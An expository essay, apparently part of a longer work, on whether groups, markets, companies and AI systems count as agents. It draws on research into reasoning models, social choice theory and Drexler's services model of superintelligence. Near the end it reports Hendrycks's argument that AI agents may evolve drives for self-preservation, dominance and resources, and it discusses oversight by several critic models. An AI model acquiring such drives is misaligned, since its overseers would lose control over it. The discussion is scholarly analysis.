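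A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through rewards for correct answers, to write out a long chain of thought before it responds. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models do well partly because their reasoning resembles a debate, even when a model works alone.

Researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same base models. They then used another AI model to detect signs of conversation in the reasoning, such as questions followed by answers, or remarks like "Wait, that can't be right". After adjusting for text length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than its ordinary counterpart's, and QwQ-32B's was about 46 points more likely.

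To test whether this style causes better answers, Kim and colleagues altered the inner workings of a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They used a method that separates a network's activity into thousands of features, and picked one that becomes active when people in conversation express surprise, as with the word "Oh!". They then strengthened this feature while the model tried to solve 1,024 number puzzles. In one such puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is

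$$(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4 = 32$$

Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When the researchers suppressed the feature instead, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

This is strong evidence that the surprise feature matters, but weaker evidence that conversation does. Strengthening other, randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening unrelated ones. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results far more often, so expressing surprise may simply lead it to recheck its last step, as a person doing sums alone might after saying "oh".

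Kim and colleagues compared conversation with monologue more directly in a separate training experiment. They trained copies of two small models on correct solutions to the same problems, written either as a dialogue between several characters or as one person's reasoning. They then trained both versions further, rewarding correct answers. After 40 steps of this further training, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 38% accuracy if it had started with dialogues and 28% if it had started with monologues. After 150 steps, Llama-3.2-3B reached 40% and 18%, respectively. The form of the reasoning therefore mattered even when the model and the problems were the same. For Qwen, starting with dialogues mainly sped up learning, since a copy that had started with neither dialogues nor monologues eventually caught up. That copy also began to question and contradict itself more as it improved, although the researchers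 rewarded it only for correct answers and proper formatting.

It is less clear that these conversations have members. Kim and colleagues had an AI model divide each chain of thought into voices and rate their personalities, and in one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical checker. They tested the method on transcripts of human debates with the names removed, where it matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time for two speakers and 69% for four. A chain of thought, however, has no real speakers to check the answers against. A single network produces every voice, so researchers cannot test one voice alone, as they could a member of Woolley's groups. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imagining it.

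Their experiments look further inside a system than the others do, so they can rule out some explanations. Block's lookup machine, for instance, has no feature that anyone could strengthen to make it solve new puzzles. But the experiments still measure success by counting correct answers, as Gode and Sunder measured it by adding up gains from trade. Someone who thinks the random traders' market understands scarcity and someone who thinks nothing in it understands anything will both expect it to achieve 99% of the possible gains. A model's higher score on number puzzles likewise does not answer Searle's Chinese room argument.

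## Whether companies and markets are agents

A group can solve a problem well without having goals of its own. Gode and Sunder's random traders captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, although none of them was trying to. Calling a group an agent therefore requires evidence that the group itself pursues goals. Companies are the natural place to look for this evidence, because people routinely talk about what a company wants, plans or believes.

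### Kuipers on companies

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, uses the textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A company does both, and it also has goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out, so Kuipers counts it as an intelligent agent. Its knowledge includes its staff's shared sense of how people do things there. Part of its reasoning follows fixed business processes. The rest starts when one employee reaches a decision and colleagues check it against the company's goals before anyone acts.

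Kuipers accepts that a tiny firm is in effect the same agent as its founder. He thinks a large company is different, and cites Apple firing its founder Steve Jobs in 1985. (Strictly speaking, Apple's board removed Jobs from his management role and he resigned a few months later.) Kuipers argues that this could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. The decision came out of a political struggle among senior managers, which he compares to the competition between nerve cells that determines which signal a brain passes on.

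The example shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was anything more than its other directors and managers, since a group of friends can also expel a member. The textbook definition of an agent is too broad to settle the question, because it also covers thermostats. A stronger argument would have to show that a company can hold beliefs or goals that differ from those of the people in it.

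### The discursive dilemma

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that groups can be agents. They define an agent as something that represents how things are and how it requires them to be, and acts on its surroundings when the two do not match (quoted in full in Dai 2024, *Beyond Personhood*). Their example is a simple robot, which meets these conditions. It is harder for a group to meet them, because its beliefs may contradict one another even if each member's beliefs are consistent.

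Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a new factory only if demand will be high (P) and the builders can finish within budget (Q).

| | P: demand will be high | Q: the factory will be within budget | P and Q: build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The board has decided that demand will be high, that the factory will be within budget, and that these two things are not both true. A company could not act sensibly on all three answers, since the first two together require it to build the factory and the third rules that out.

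The board could avoid inconsistency by voting only on P and Q and letting the conclusion follow. The company then builds the factory although Ben and Carla, two of its three directors, think it should not. If the board instead votes only on whether to build, the company rejects the factory but has to give up P or Q, each of which most directors accept. Under either procedure, a company that stays consistent ends up with a view that most of its directors reject. Under the first procedure, if there are three conditions and each director doubts a different one, every condition passes two to one and the company builds a factory that all three directors oppose.

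List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no cleverer way of combining votes avoids the problem. They showed that no procedure can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works for any consistent set of opinions that the members may hold.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.
- It counts every member equally.
- It decides each proposition only by the members' opinions on that proposition, and by the same rule for all of them.

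The proof is short for three directors. If the procedure counts everyone equally and treats all propositions alike, its verdict on a proposition depends only on how many directors accept it. Two directors accept P and one accepts "not P", and the company has to adopt exactly one of these. So the procedure must either adopt whatever has two supporters and reject whatever has one, or do the reverse. In the first case, the company adopts P and adopts Q but rejects "P and Q", which only one director accepts. In the second, it adopts "P and Q" but rejects both P and Q. Both results are contradictory.

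A company therefore has to give up at least one condition. It could require a majority of more than two-thirds, but on a board of three that means unanimity, and this board would have no view on any of the questions. It could let one director decide everything, but then the company's views would be that director's. List and Pettit prefer to treat some propositions as premises and let them determine the rest. The same three people with the same opinions can then reach different decisions under different procedures, so an outsider could not work out the company's position on the factory by asking each director about it.

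### The individualist reply

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the corporation as the standard example of a group that is an agent in its own right. It also reports an objection from the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act and are responsible for what they do. On this view, talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts.

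Individualists can support this by pointing out that people do not always vote sincerely. Suppose Ben knows that the board will derive its decision from P and Q, and he cares more about stopping the factory than about an accurate forecast. He can vote against P even though he believes it. P then fails by two votes to one, and the company does not build. Carla could get the same result by voting against Q. The outcome then depends on the directors' priorities, and the procedure that was supposed to give the company a mind of its own has made no difference.

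This works well for a small board whose members know one another's opinions and vote on everything at one meeting, but less well for a large company. There, the sales department may forecast demand in March and the engineers may estimate costs in May. By the time the directors meet in July, the bank has lent money based on both figures, and rejecting the factory would mean disowning one of them. The people who produced the figures may not have known that the decision about the factory depended on their work, in which case they had no reason to misstate what they believed.

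Even after Ben's trick, the company's views differ from its directors'. The company now has an official forecast of low demand, which both Anna and Ben believe is wrong. Ben's motives are needed to explain how the company got this forecast, but the forecast itself explains why buyers in another department, who have never met Ben, order less steel.

Both sides agree that a company is nothing more than people organised in a certain way. Someone with a complete account of every director, clerk and procedure could presumably predict everything the company does. The two sides disagree about whether treating the company as an agent captures something that would be hard to see in such an account. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to test this.

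### Predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires

The simplest test of whether a system is an agent is whether treating it as having beliefs and goals, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, helps to predict what it does. The stance adds almost nothing for a thermostat but is much more useful for a company. An airline manager who cuts fares on a busy route can predict that a rival will match them, without knowing who sets the rival's fares. The prediction would probably still hold if the rival replaced its pricing staff, whereas anyone predicting from the individuals would have to study the new ones.

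The stance is only partly useful for a market. Traders often say that the market expects a cut in interest rates, and bond prices do reflect something like a shared forecast. It is harder to say what the market wants. Some traders will profit if prices rise and others if they fall, so the forecast does not identify a result they are all trying to bring about.

Even when treating a system as an agent predicts its behaviour well, more than one goal may fit. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a mathematical account of treating a system "as if" it were an agent, without taking a position on whether true agency requires more. Both it and its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), hold that people can usually interpret one system as an agent in many ways. For example, a thermostat's goal could be to keep the room at 20 degrees or to keep its own sensor at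 20 degrees. The two interpretations lead to different predictions only in unusual cases, such as when somebody puts a hot lamp beside the sensor and the room goes cold. Similarly, in a good year, a company pursuing profit may behave just like one pursuing growth.

### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between explanations into a calculation. They describe a device by its reactions to each situation, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less competently. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, and A its probability if the system is an agent. If the observer starts by thinking both equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

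$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{A}{A + D}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, which still allowed about $10^{14}$ different sets of reactions. Described as an agent, it had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The table gives the odds implied by their results.

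| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

Something can count as an agent even if it is inefficient or changes its goals. The blue balloon was so hard to reach that a goal explained the triangle's slow route better than a set of reactions did. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the device explanation worked better than any single fixed goal, but an explanation that allowed occasional changes of goal worked best. Without allowing for such changes, a firm that stops making typewriters and starts making computers could look as if it had no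 goals.

A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical and goal-based explanations of it are about equally simple. One can say that it turns on the heating when the temperature is too low, or that it tries to keep the temperature close to its setting. Orseau and colleagues contrast it with the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but describing it as wanting to win at Go takes only a few words.

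Orseau and colleagues did not apply their method to companies or markets, but one can guess the results. A large company is like the Go network because a description of every employee's habits would fill many volumes, while the assumption that the company seeks profit is short and predicts many of its decisions. Gode and Sunder's market is the opposite. The auction rules and a one-line trading strategy describe it completely, so assuming a goal would explain little more. Real traders are more complicated, but much of what a wheat market does still follows from the rule that the price rises when buyers want more than sellers offer.

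### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it is not trying to stop the water. The paper points out that the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slides the other way the rest of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

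$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the mouse heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that is an agent will start to head left once it has had time to learn this. It will also head left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. By changing the ice and the cheese separately, an experimenter can find out both that the mouse is making a decision and what it is trying to get.

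An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, and remark that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

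A company easily passes this test. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a firm that sets its price to maximise profit and would choose a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

A market adapts to some consequences but not to others. If a new disease makes wheat from one region inedible, buyers there stop buying and the price falls. But if fertiliser from the wheat fields starts to poison a fishery downstream, the harm will not affect the price unless someone has to pay for it. A company that owned both the fields and the fishery would probably use less fertiliser. The wheat market adapts when the consequences reach someone who trades in it, as we would expect if the traders are agents and the market is not. A market together with a legislature that can rewrite its rules is a different system from the market alone, just as a thermostat together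 with its designers is different from the thermostat.

| Test | Thermostat | Company | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do beliefs and desires predict what it does? | Yes, but they add little | Yes | In part; its desires are unclear |
| Does a goal explain it better than a mechanism? | About equal | Probably | Probably not for a simple auction; uncertain for others |
| Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Not without its designers | Yes | Only if the effects reach its traders |

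The adaptation test requires a model that separates ordinary events, such as the mouse's move, from the mechanisms behind them, such as its rule for choosing moves. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes something a mechanism. The same system can therefore appear to contain an agent in one model but not in another. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that a model's level of detail can affect whether any agents appear in it.

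### Agents made of agents

The level of detail matters especially for groups, because a detailed model may show several agents where a simpler one shows a single agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common type of AI system that learns from rewards and has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the action the critic rates most highly, and the critic tries only to make its ratings match the rewards that follow. The system as a whole is trying to get rewards, although neither part is.

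Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) explain in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* why calling a group an agent can be more than a figure of speech. They call a group a collective agent if its joint actions can be predicted by treating them as rational and goal-directed. The simple model of the group must also faithfully summarize the detailed model of its members, so that a change in circumstances leads to matching results in both. The actor and critic together meet this standard.

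In many companies, a salesperson may care only about meeting a target and an analyst only about making accurate forecasts. If managers set the targets from the forecasts, the company can pursue profit even though neither employee does.

Jørgensen and colleagues also note that anything can count as an agent under their definition if it is given a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, since whatever it does is then the best it could do. They call such agency trivial, and reserve the non-trivial kind for systems whose behaviour changes with the circumstances. In an appendix, they show that a group can fail to be a collective agent under one conception of rationality but count as one under another.

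These restrictions exclude some human collectives. *The other superintelligence* finds no reasonable definition of an intelligent agent that would do so, and it applies the term to whole cultures and countries. But strangers who cross a railway station at the same time are also a collective, and treating them as one rational agent would predict nothing. Whether a country qualifies depends on how its institutions turn its citizens' actions into a policy, which may be coherent in wartime and chaotic during a constitutional crisis.

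All these tests concern how systems behave. Dai contrasts this "mechanistic" idea of agency with a "volitional" one, in which an agent makes decisions according to its own desires. A company has a weaker claim to be an agent in the volitional sense. Kuipers himself doubts that companies are conscious, and thinks they lack imagination. He writes that the ability to envision a new product belonged to Jobs, even if Apple had the resources to make it.

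### The invisible hand

Attempts to control markets can make Adam Smith's invisible hand seem like an agent that resists. When a government caps the price of bread, queues form, the bread gets worse, and some bakers keep loaves for friends or for customers who pay extra. When a government bans a trade, intermediaries or smugglers often move the goods. When a currency collapses, people use foreign notes or barter.

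It would be hard to find out what a market thinks, so one might look instead for four outward signs of agency:

- It persists over time and adapts to changes in its surroundings.
- Past dealings affect its later behaviour in ways that do not come down to any one participant.
- Different kinds of interference produce different, organised responses, and not just a general decline.
- It recovers after a disruption.

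Markets show all four. Stocks of grain, contracts and debts carry the effects of past trades into the future, and no single trader controls them. Price caps lead to queues and bans to smuggling, but ordinary trade usually returns when the controls end.

A river shows all four signs too. It lasts for centuries, it adjusts to rainfall, and past floods have shaped the bed it now runs in. A dam turns it into a lake, and high embankments make it flow faster. If engineers remove the dam, the river flows again. These signs are therefore too weak to distinguish an agent from any stable system with a history.

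Individual choices can also explain how a market responds to a price cap. Suppose a loaf would normally sell for 5 dollars and the law limits the price to 3. A shopper who values the loaf at 5 dollars will wait in line for as long as the time is worth up to 2 dollars to them. People keep joining the queue until the wait is about that long. Each joins for their own reasons, without needing to know anything about the market as a whole.

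The queue would also be a strange choice for an agent whose goal was to supply people with bread. Shoppers lose time, bakers gain nothing from the waiting, and the low price gives nobody a reason to bake more.

However, explaining what a company or market does in terms of individuals does not by itself rule out its being an agent. A scientist might one day explain everything a person does in terms of brain cells, and the person would still be an agent. Agency depends on whether the parts' activities combine to pursue a consistent set of goals.

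### Whether a market has one set of goals

Economics offers some support for the idea that a market maximises something. In 1960 the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi showed that, under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. A person's utility is a measure of how well off they are by their own standards. The assumptions include perfect competition and no effects on outsiders, so the result doesn't cover the poisoned fishery. The less an extra dollar would add to a person's utility, the more weight that person gets, so rich people usually count for more.

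A small example shows what the weights mean. A baker owns 10 loaves and 5 fish, and a fisherman owns 5 fish. They like both foods equally, and each has a utility equal to the logarithm of the number of loaves plus the logarithm of the number of fish. There are 10 loaves and 10 fish in all, so a loaf and a fish have the same price. The baker owns three-quarters of the total value and ends up with 7.5 loaves and 7.5 fish, while the fisherman gets 2.5 of each. This is exactly the division that maximises

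$$3\,U_{\text{baker}} + 1\,U_{\text{fisherman}}$$

The market therefore behaves like an agent that cares three times as much about the baker as about the fisherman. But suppose a flood sweeps away the baker's fish before they trade. Fish are now twice as expensive as loaves, so the fisherman's 5 fish are worth as much as the baker's 10 loaves. They each end up with 5 loaves and 2.5 fish, as if an agent had given both of them a weight of 1. An agent with the original goal would still have given the baker three-quarters of what remained. The market's apparent goal changed because the flood changed what the two people owned.

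Negishi's theorem shows that some set of weights on people's utilities fits each equilibrium, but not that the same set fits every equilibrium. An agent with stable goals would need the same weights throughout.

Economists often make a related simplification by treating an economy as one imaginary person whose choices match everyone's combined total. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), the economist Alan Kirman argued that this has no sound basis, because sensible individuals can make choices that, added together, no single sensible person would make. Even if the imaginary person fits the present data, their reaction to a new tax may differ from the real population's. The imaginary person may also prefer one situation to another when everyone in the economy prefers the reverse.

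### A market of vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher John Wentworth explained that a market may have no single ranking of outcomes because each trader can veto a change by refusing to trade. The market therefore moves from one outcome to another only if at least one trader gains and none loses.

In a market with two traders, the pair (3,2) means that the first gets a payoff of 3 and the second gets 2. From (2,2), the market can move to (3,2) or (2,3). But it will never move from (3,2) to (2,3), because the first trader would refuse, or from (2,3) to (3,2), because the second would.

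No single ranking fits all of these choices. If one did, (3,2) and (2,3) would have to be equally good, since the market will not exchange either for the other. The market will move from (3,2) to (4,2), so (4,2) would have to rank above (3,2), and therefore above (2,3) too. Yet the market will not move from (2,3) to (4,2), because the second trader would lose 1.

Where the market ends up depends on the order of the offers. If (3,2) comes first, the market can go on to (4,2), but if (2,3) comes first, it stays there even when someone offers (4,2). Nobody can exploit the market by leading it in a circle to a worse position, because each trader will veto any loss, though a person who behaved this way might seem irrational. Wentworth concluded that a system can be consistent, in the sense that it can't be exploited this way, without having a single set of goals, and that it may be better described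 as a committee of smaller agents.

The argument assumes that the traders cannot compensate each other. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars and the market is at (2,3). The first trader would gain 2 dollars from a move to (4,2) and could pay the second 1.50 to agree. They would end up with 2.50 and 3.50, which is better for both. If such payments are always possible, the market will move to whichever outcome has the highest total. A single ranking then does fit, with (4,2) on top and (3,2) and (2,3) tied below it.

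Real markets use money, so this is a serious limitation. But payments do not produce a permanent ranking of everything people care about. How much someone will pay for a loaf depends on how much money they have, and as in the flood example, a change in wealth can change what the market appears to value. Payments also do nothing for people who cannot take part in the bargain, such as future generations.

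Contracts can have a similar effect even if the payoffs are not in money. Suppose the two traders start at (2,2) and expect to receive two offers. The first is equally likely to be (3,2) or (2,3), and the second is equally likely to be (4,2) or (2,4). If each keeps a veto, the first trader will finish with 4, 3, 2 or 2, for an average of 2.75, and the second trader has the same average. If they agree in advance to accept whichever outcome has the higher total, they will finish at (4,2) or (2,4), and each can expect 3, so both benefit from giving up their vetoes. In a 2023 follow-up, *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell made this kind of argument.

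### How a company gets closer to one set of goals

A company is largely a collection of such contracts. Employees agree to follow instructions in return for a salary, and shareholders give up the right to veto each decision in return for a share of the profits. A manager can move staff between projects even if some of them would prefer to stay. This is one reason companies do better than markets on tests of agency.

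Voting alone would not be enough to give a company consistent preferences. Suppose Anna would rather spend the company's money on a factory than on advertising, and on advertising than on a dividend. Ben's order is advertising, dividend, factory, and Carla's is dividend, factory, advertising. By two votes to one, the board prefers the factory to advertising, advertising to a dividend, and a dividend to the factory, so it could keep changing its decision for ever. Companies avoid this by letting a chief executive decide, or by having a chair set the order of the votes. Jørgensen and colleagues treat collective agency as a matter of degree for this kind of reason, and they use their framework to measure how far different voting methods turn a set of voters into one agent.

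Even a well-organised company may not have a single, fixed goal. Kuipers describes the usual goal of a business corporation as increasing shareholder value, but he adds that American law also lets directors consider employees, customers and the community, provided they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. The directors decide how to weigh these interests, and a new board may weigh them differently.

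## The case that superintelligent AI could lack a personality

Some writers expect superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human performance in virtually all intellectual fields, to lack a personality, but they disagree about what would be missing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, both known for their warnings about advanced AI, describe a single agent with powerful goals and nothing like a human character. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a collection of services with no overall goal. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), expect a society of people and AI agents with many goals and characters but no single self.

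### A goal-seeker without a human character

People who assume that an AI would resent its makers, get bored or feel grateful make a mistake similar to one Yudkowsky described in a 2008 essay on the risks of AI. Old science fiction magazine covers showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman, though a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on who is looking at her.

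In a passage that Drexler quotes, Bostrom writes that human minds "form a tiny cluster" in the much larger space of possible minds. He illustrates this in *Superintelligence* by comparing the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Among all possible minds, the two would be nearly identical. Their personalities seem about as different as two can be only because people judge by the humans they know.

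Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He sees no contradiction in a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular beach.

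The standard formula for choosing an action shows why the two can come apart:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here P is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U is how well o satisfies the agent's goal. The agent picks the action with the highest score. Greater knowledge makes P more accurate, but U can stay the same.

Suppose a route-planning app compares a motorway with a country road. The motorway is 60 kilometres long and takes 40 minutes when clear or 70 in a traffic jam. If the two are equally likely, it takes 55 minutes on average. The country road is 45 kilometres long and always takes an hour. The app should recommend the motorway to a driver who wants to save time and the country road to one who wants to save distance. Better information about the roads would help both drivers, but it would not settle which of them has the right goal.

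The words "more or less" in the orthogonality thesis allow for exceptions. A very simple system cannot pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a system whose goal was to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Developers train language models on human writing, so real AI systems may be much less alien than a mind chosen at random from all possible minds.

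A goal-seeker of this kind need not feel any desire. A chess engine, for example, will take an undefended queen without feeling anything. *Computers Don't Want* (2025) is a sceptical blog post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It interprets the book as arguing that AI has no wants of its own, but that people can still reason about it as though it did. This way of reasoning is Dennett's intentional stance.

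Drexler objects that Bostrom's warning does not go far enough. Economists and mathematicians developed the idea of a rational agent as an idealised human decision-maker. Writers on AI remove the human values and limitations from this idea but keep the role of a mind in guiding one individual's decisions, which Drexler calls a "mind-shaped slot". In his view, systems that resemble minds are themselves a tiny cluster among all possible intelligent systems.

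This is a good objection to assuming that every superintelligence would be a single goal-seeker, but it doesn't show that a single goal-seeker is impossible. The claim that a superintelligence could lack a personality also has another difficulty, because personality in the everyday sense includes values. A system that pursued one goal for centuries, in ways people came to recognise as patient or ruthless, would have at least part of a personality. The claim is therefore clearest if it means that the system would have no human temperament or manner.

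### Learning and doing

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, and Bostrom defines superintelligence similarly. Drexler points out that these definitions are about what a system can do, whereas people often use "intelligent" to describe how well someone learns. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even if she can do little so far. But if a drug stopped an expert from forming new long-term memories, people would still call her intelligent because she could still solve hard problems.

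In people, the ability to learn and the ability to act nearly always go together, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a model, test it, and release a fixed version that can work without learning anything more. In reinforcement learning, for example, rewards shape a system's behaviour during training, but the finished system acts without receiving any. Developers can also collect data from thousands of cars or robots, train one improved model on it, and send every machine a copy.

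A person's character develops over one continuous life, in which each success or humiliation may change it. A fixed model that runs as thousands of separate copies has no such life. It could still have a consistent manner, and may keep it more reliably than a person does because the model never changes.

The separation between training and use may not last. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes today's models as frozen after training but lists continual learning among the abilities that researchers are trying to add. A system that kept learning from its own work would be more like a person in this respect.

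### A pool of services

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. General intelligence requires the ability to develop new abilities. Drexler treats developing them as another service, which a system can provide without changing itself.

If a hospital needed software to read a new type of scan, one AI service could discuss the requirements with doctors, a second could collect example images, and others could design, train and test the program. The resulting program would only read scans. The same services could then build software for a bank or a shipyard. Together they could eventually handle almost any task, though no single system could. Drexler calls this general capacity "a pool of functionality".

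Mathematicians have shown that anyone whose choices meet certain standards of consistency acts as if maximising some measure of value. Writers on AI sometimes infer from this that a highly rational AI would try to reshape the world to suit its goals. Drexler answers that the standards are easy to meet, since a system that acts only once, or never, cannot choose inconsistently. He also argues that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, as Bostrom holds, a superintelligent system could have the goal of translating one document and then stopping.

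Drexler gives several reasons why many such services need not add up to one large agent:

- There is no standard way to combine the goals of separate agents into one.
- Services can compete or criticise one another, which is useful to their clients.
- A client can consult one service without consulting its rival, which would make no sense if they were a single agent.
- Some services are fixed functions that turn an input into an output, so they cannot negotiate or change their behaviour to suit another system's purposes.

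A system whose parts have separate aims can still have a common goal. An actor-critic system, for example, pursues rewards as a whole, although neither part does. Drexler's reasons show that services could stay separate, but not that they always would, and he accepts that people should worry about agent-like behaviour emerging from them unintentionally.

A service can also have a persona when charm is part of the product, as it is for some chatbots but not for a program that reads scans. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships with people and keep conversations going for as long as possible.

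### Who makes the plan

Services that perform small tasks are easy to imagine without a mind in charge, but a large project seems to need someone who holds the whole plan together. In 2023 Drexler proposed an arrangement for such projects that he calls the open agency model. For a new factory, it might work as follows:

1. People describe the factory they want, and several AI models each propose plans. Most of the plans end up in the bin.
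2. Other models compare the plans and look for flaws.
3. People choose a plan or ask for changes.
4. Specialised systems carry out the separate jobs, each with a budget and a schedule.
5. Further systems monitor the results, so that people can revise the plan.

No system in this arrangement has to adopt the factory as its own goal. Drexler (2025) adds in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that organisations already handle large projects this way. He would limit the authority and resources of the systems that act, but not their intelligence, because a more intelligent system would do better in any of the roles.

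Drexler's model fits how a well-run construction company works. This weakens it as an account of intelligence without an agent, because on List and Pettit's theory a company can be an agent even though its decisions pass through many departments. Drexler can reply that people would supply the goals in his arrangement, but this depends on how much they decide, since a manager who approves every proposal without reading it has left the decision to whoever wrote it.

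Drexler also stresses that the model describes roles, and that one very capable AI model could in principle fill any or all of them. This would weaken the protection that separate roles provide. Suppose each critic overlooks a serious flaw 10% of the time. If three critics make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three overlook it is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

If three critics are copies of one model and fail in exactly the same cases, the chance that all three fail is still 0.1, a hundred times higher than if they failed independently. The benefit of using several critics therefore depends heavily on their diversity, which Drexler asks for.

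### What training selects for

Drexler argued in November 2025 that AI services will not develop goals of their own by default, because the process that produces AI systems differs from the one that produced animals. Evolution acts on whole organisms. An animal that dies before reproducing passes nothing on, so every living animal descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce. In animals, the drive to survive comes before everything else, and intelligence evolved to serve it.

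AI developers instead adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at a task. For a language model learning to predict text, the usual measure of error is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If p was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and if p was 0.9, it is about 0.11. Training changes the parameters to reduce the average loss. The loss is the same whether the model runs for another ten years or its developers delete it that evening, so this training gives no direct reward for staying in existence.

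The table summarises the contrast, drawing on the 2019 report and on *The Resource Frame*, a retitled version of the November essay.

| Feature | Organisms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Continued existence | Necessary, because death ends an organism's contribution to evolution | Optional, because people can start a copy when they need one |
| Acting on the world | Necessary for survival | Optional, because a system can respond without starting anything |
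| Source of learning | The individual's own experience | Data pooled from many sources |
| Goals | The purpose that all abilities serve | Patterns among many others that the system has learned |

Drexler calls the result responsive agency, meaning that an AI system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role. He compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, because people keep the systems they find useful and pleasing. He thinks this selection has its own dangers. Social media companies optimised their products for attention, which led to addiction and polarisation even though the software had no hostile goal.

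The comparison with animals supports only part of the claim. Breeders made dogs dependent on people without removing their hunger, fear or temperament, and often deliberately selected for temperament. People may likewise prefer an AI assistant that seems warm or funny. Selection for usefulness could therefore produce a system that has no ambitions but still has something like a personality.

A second problem is that training can produce traits that nobody aimed for. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet it produced people who use contraception. A loss function that doesn't include survival is evidence against a built-in survival drive, but it does not prove that a trained system will have no goals.

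Drexler accepts that goal-seeking can arise in other ways. Language models learn from the writing of people who valued their lives and sought power, and may imitate those people in some contexts. Reinforcement learning, designs that keep a goal active over time, and commercial pressure can also encourage goal-seeking. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks developers can prevent or limit it because it depends on particular choices. He adds that training a system to win a game does not teach it to want to play often, or at all.

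Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* describes an opposing argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects AI systems to evolve by natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Hendrycks and Drexler agree that selection matters but expect different kinds. Drexler's comparison with dogs fits better if people decide which systems to keep. But if AI agents copy themselves and compete for computers or money, those that spread most successfully will become common, whether or not anyone finds them useful. Competition between companies and demand for AI that can do long tasks unsupervised may push developers towards such agents.

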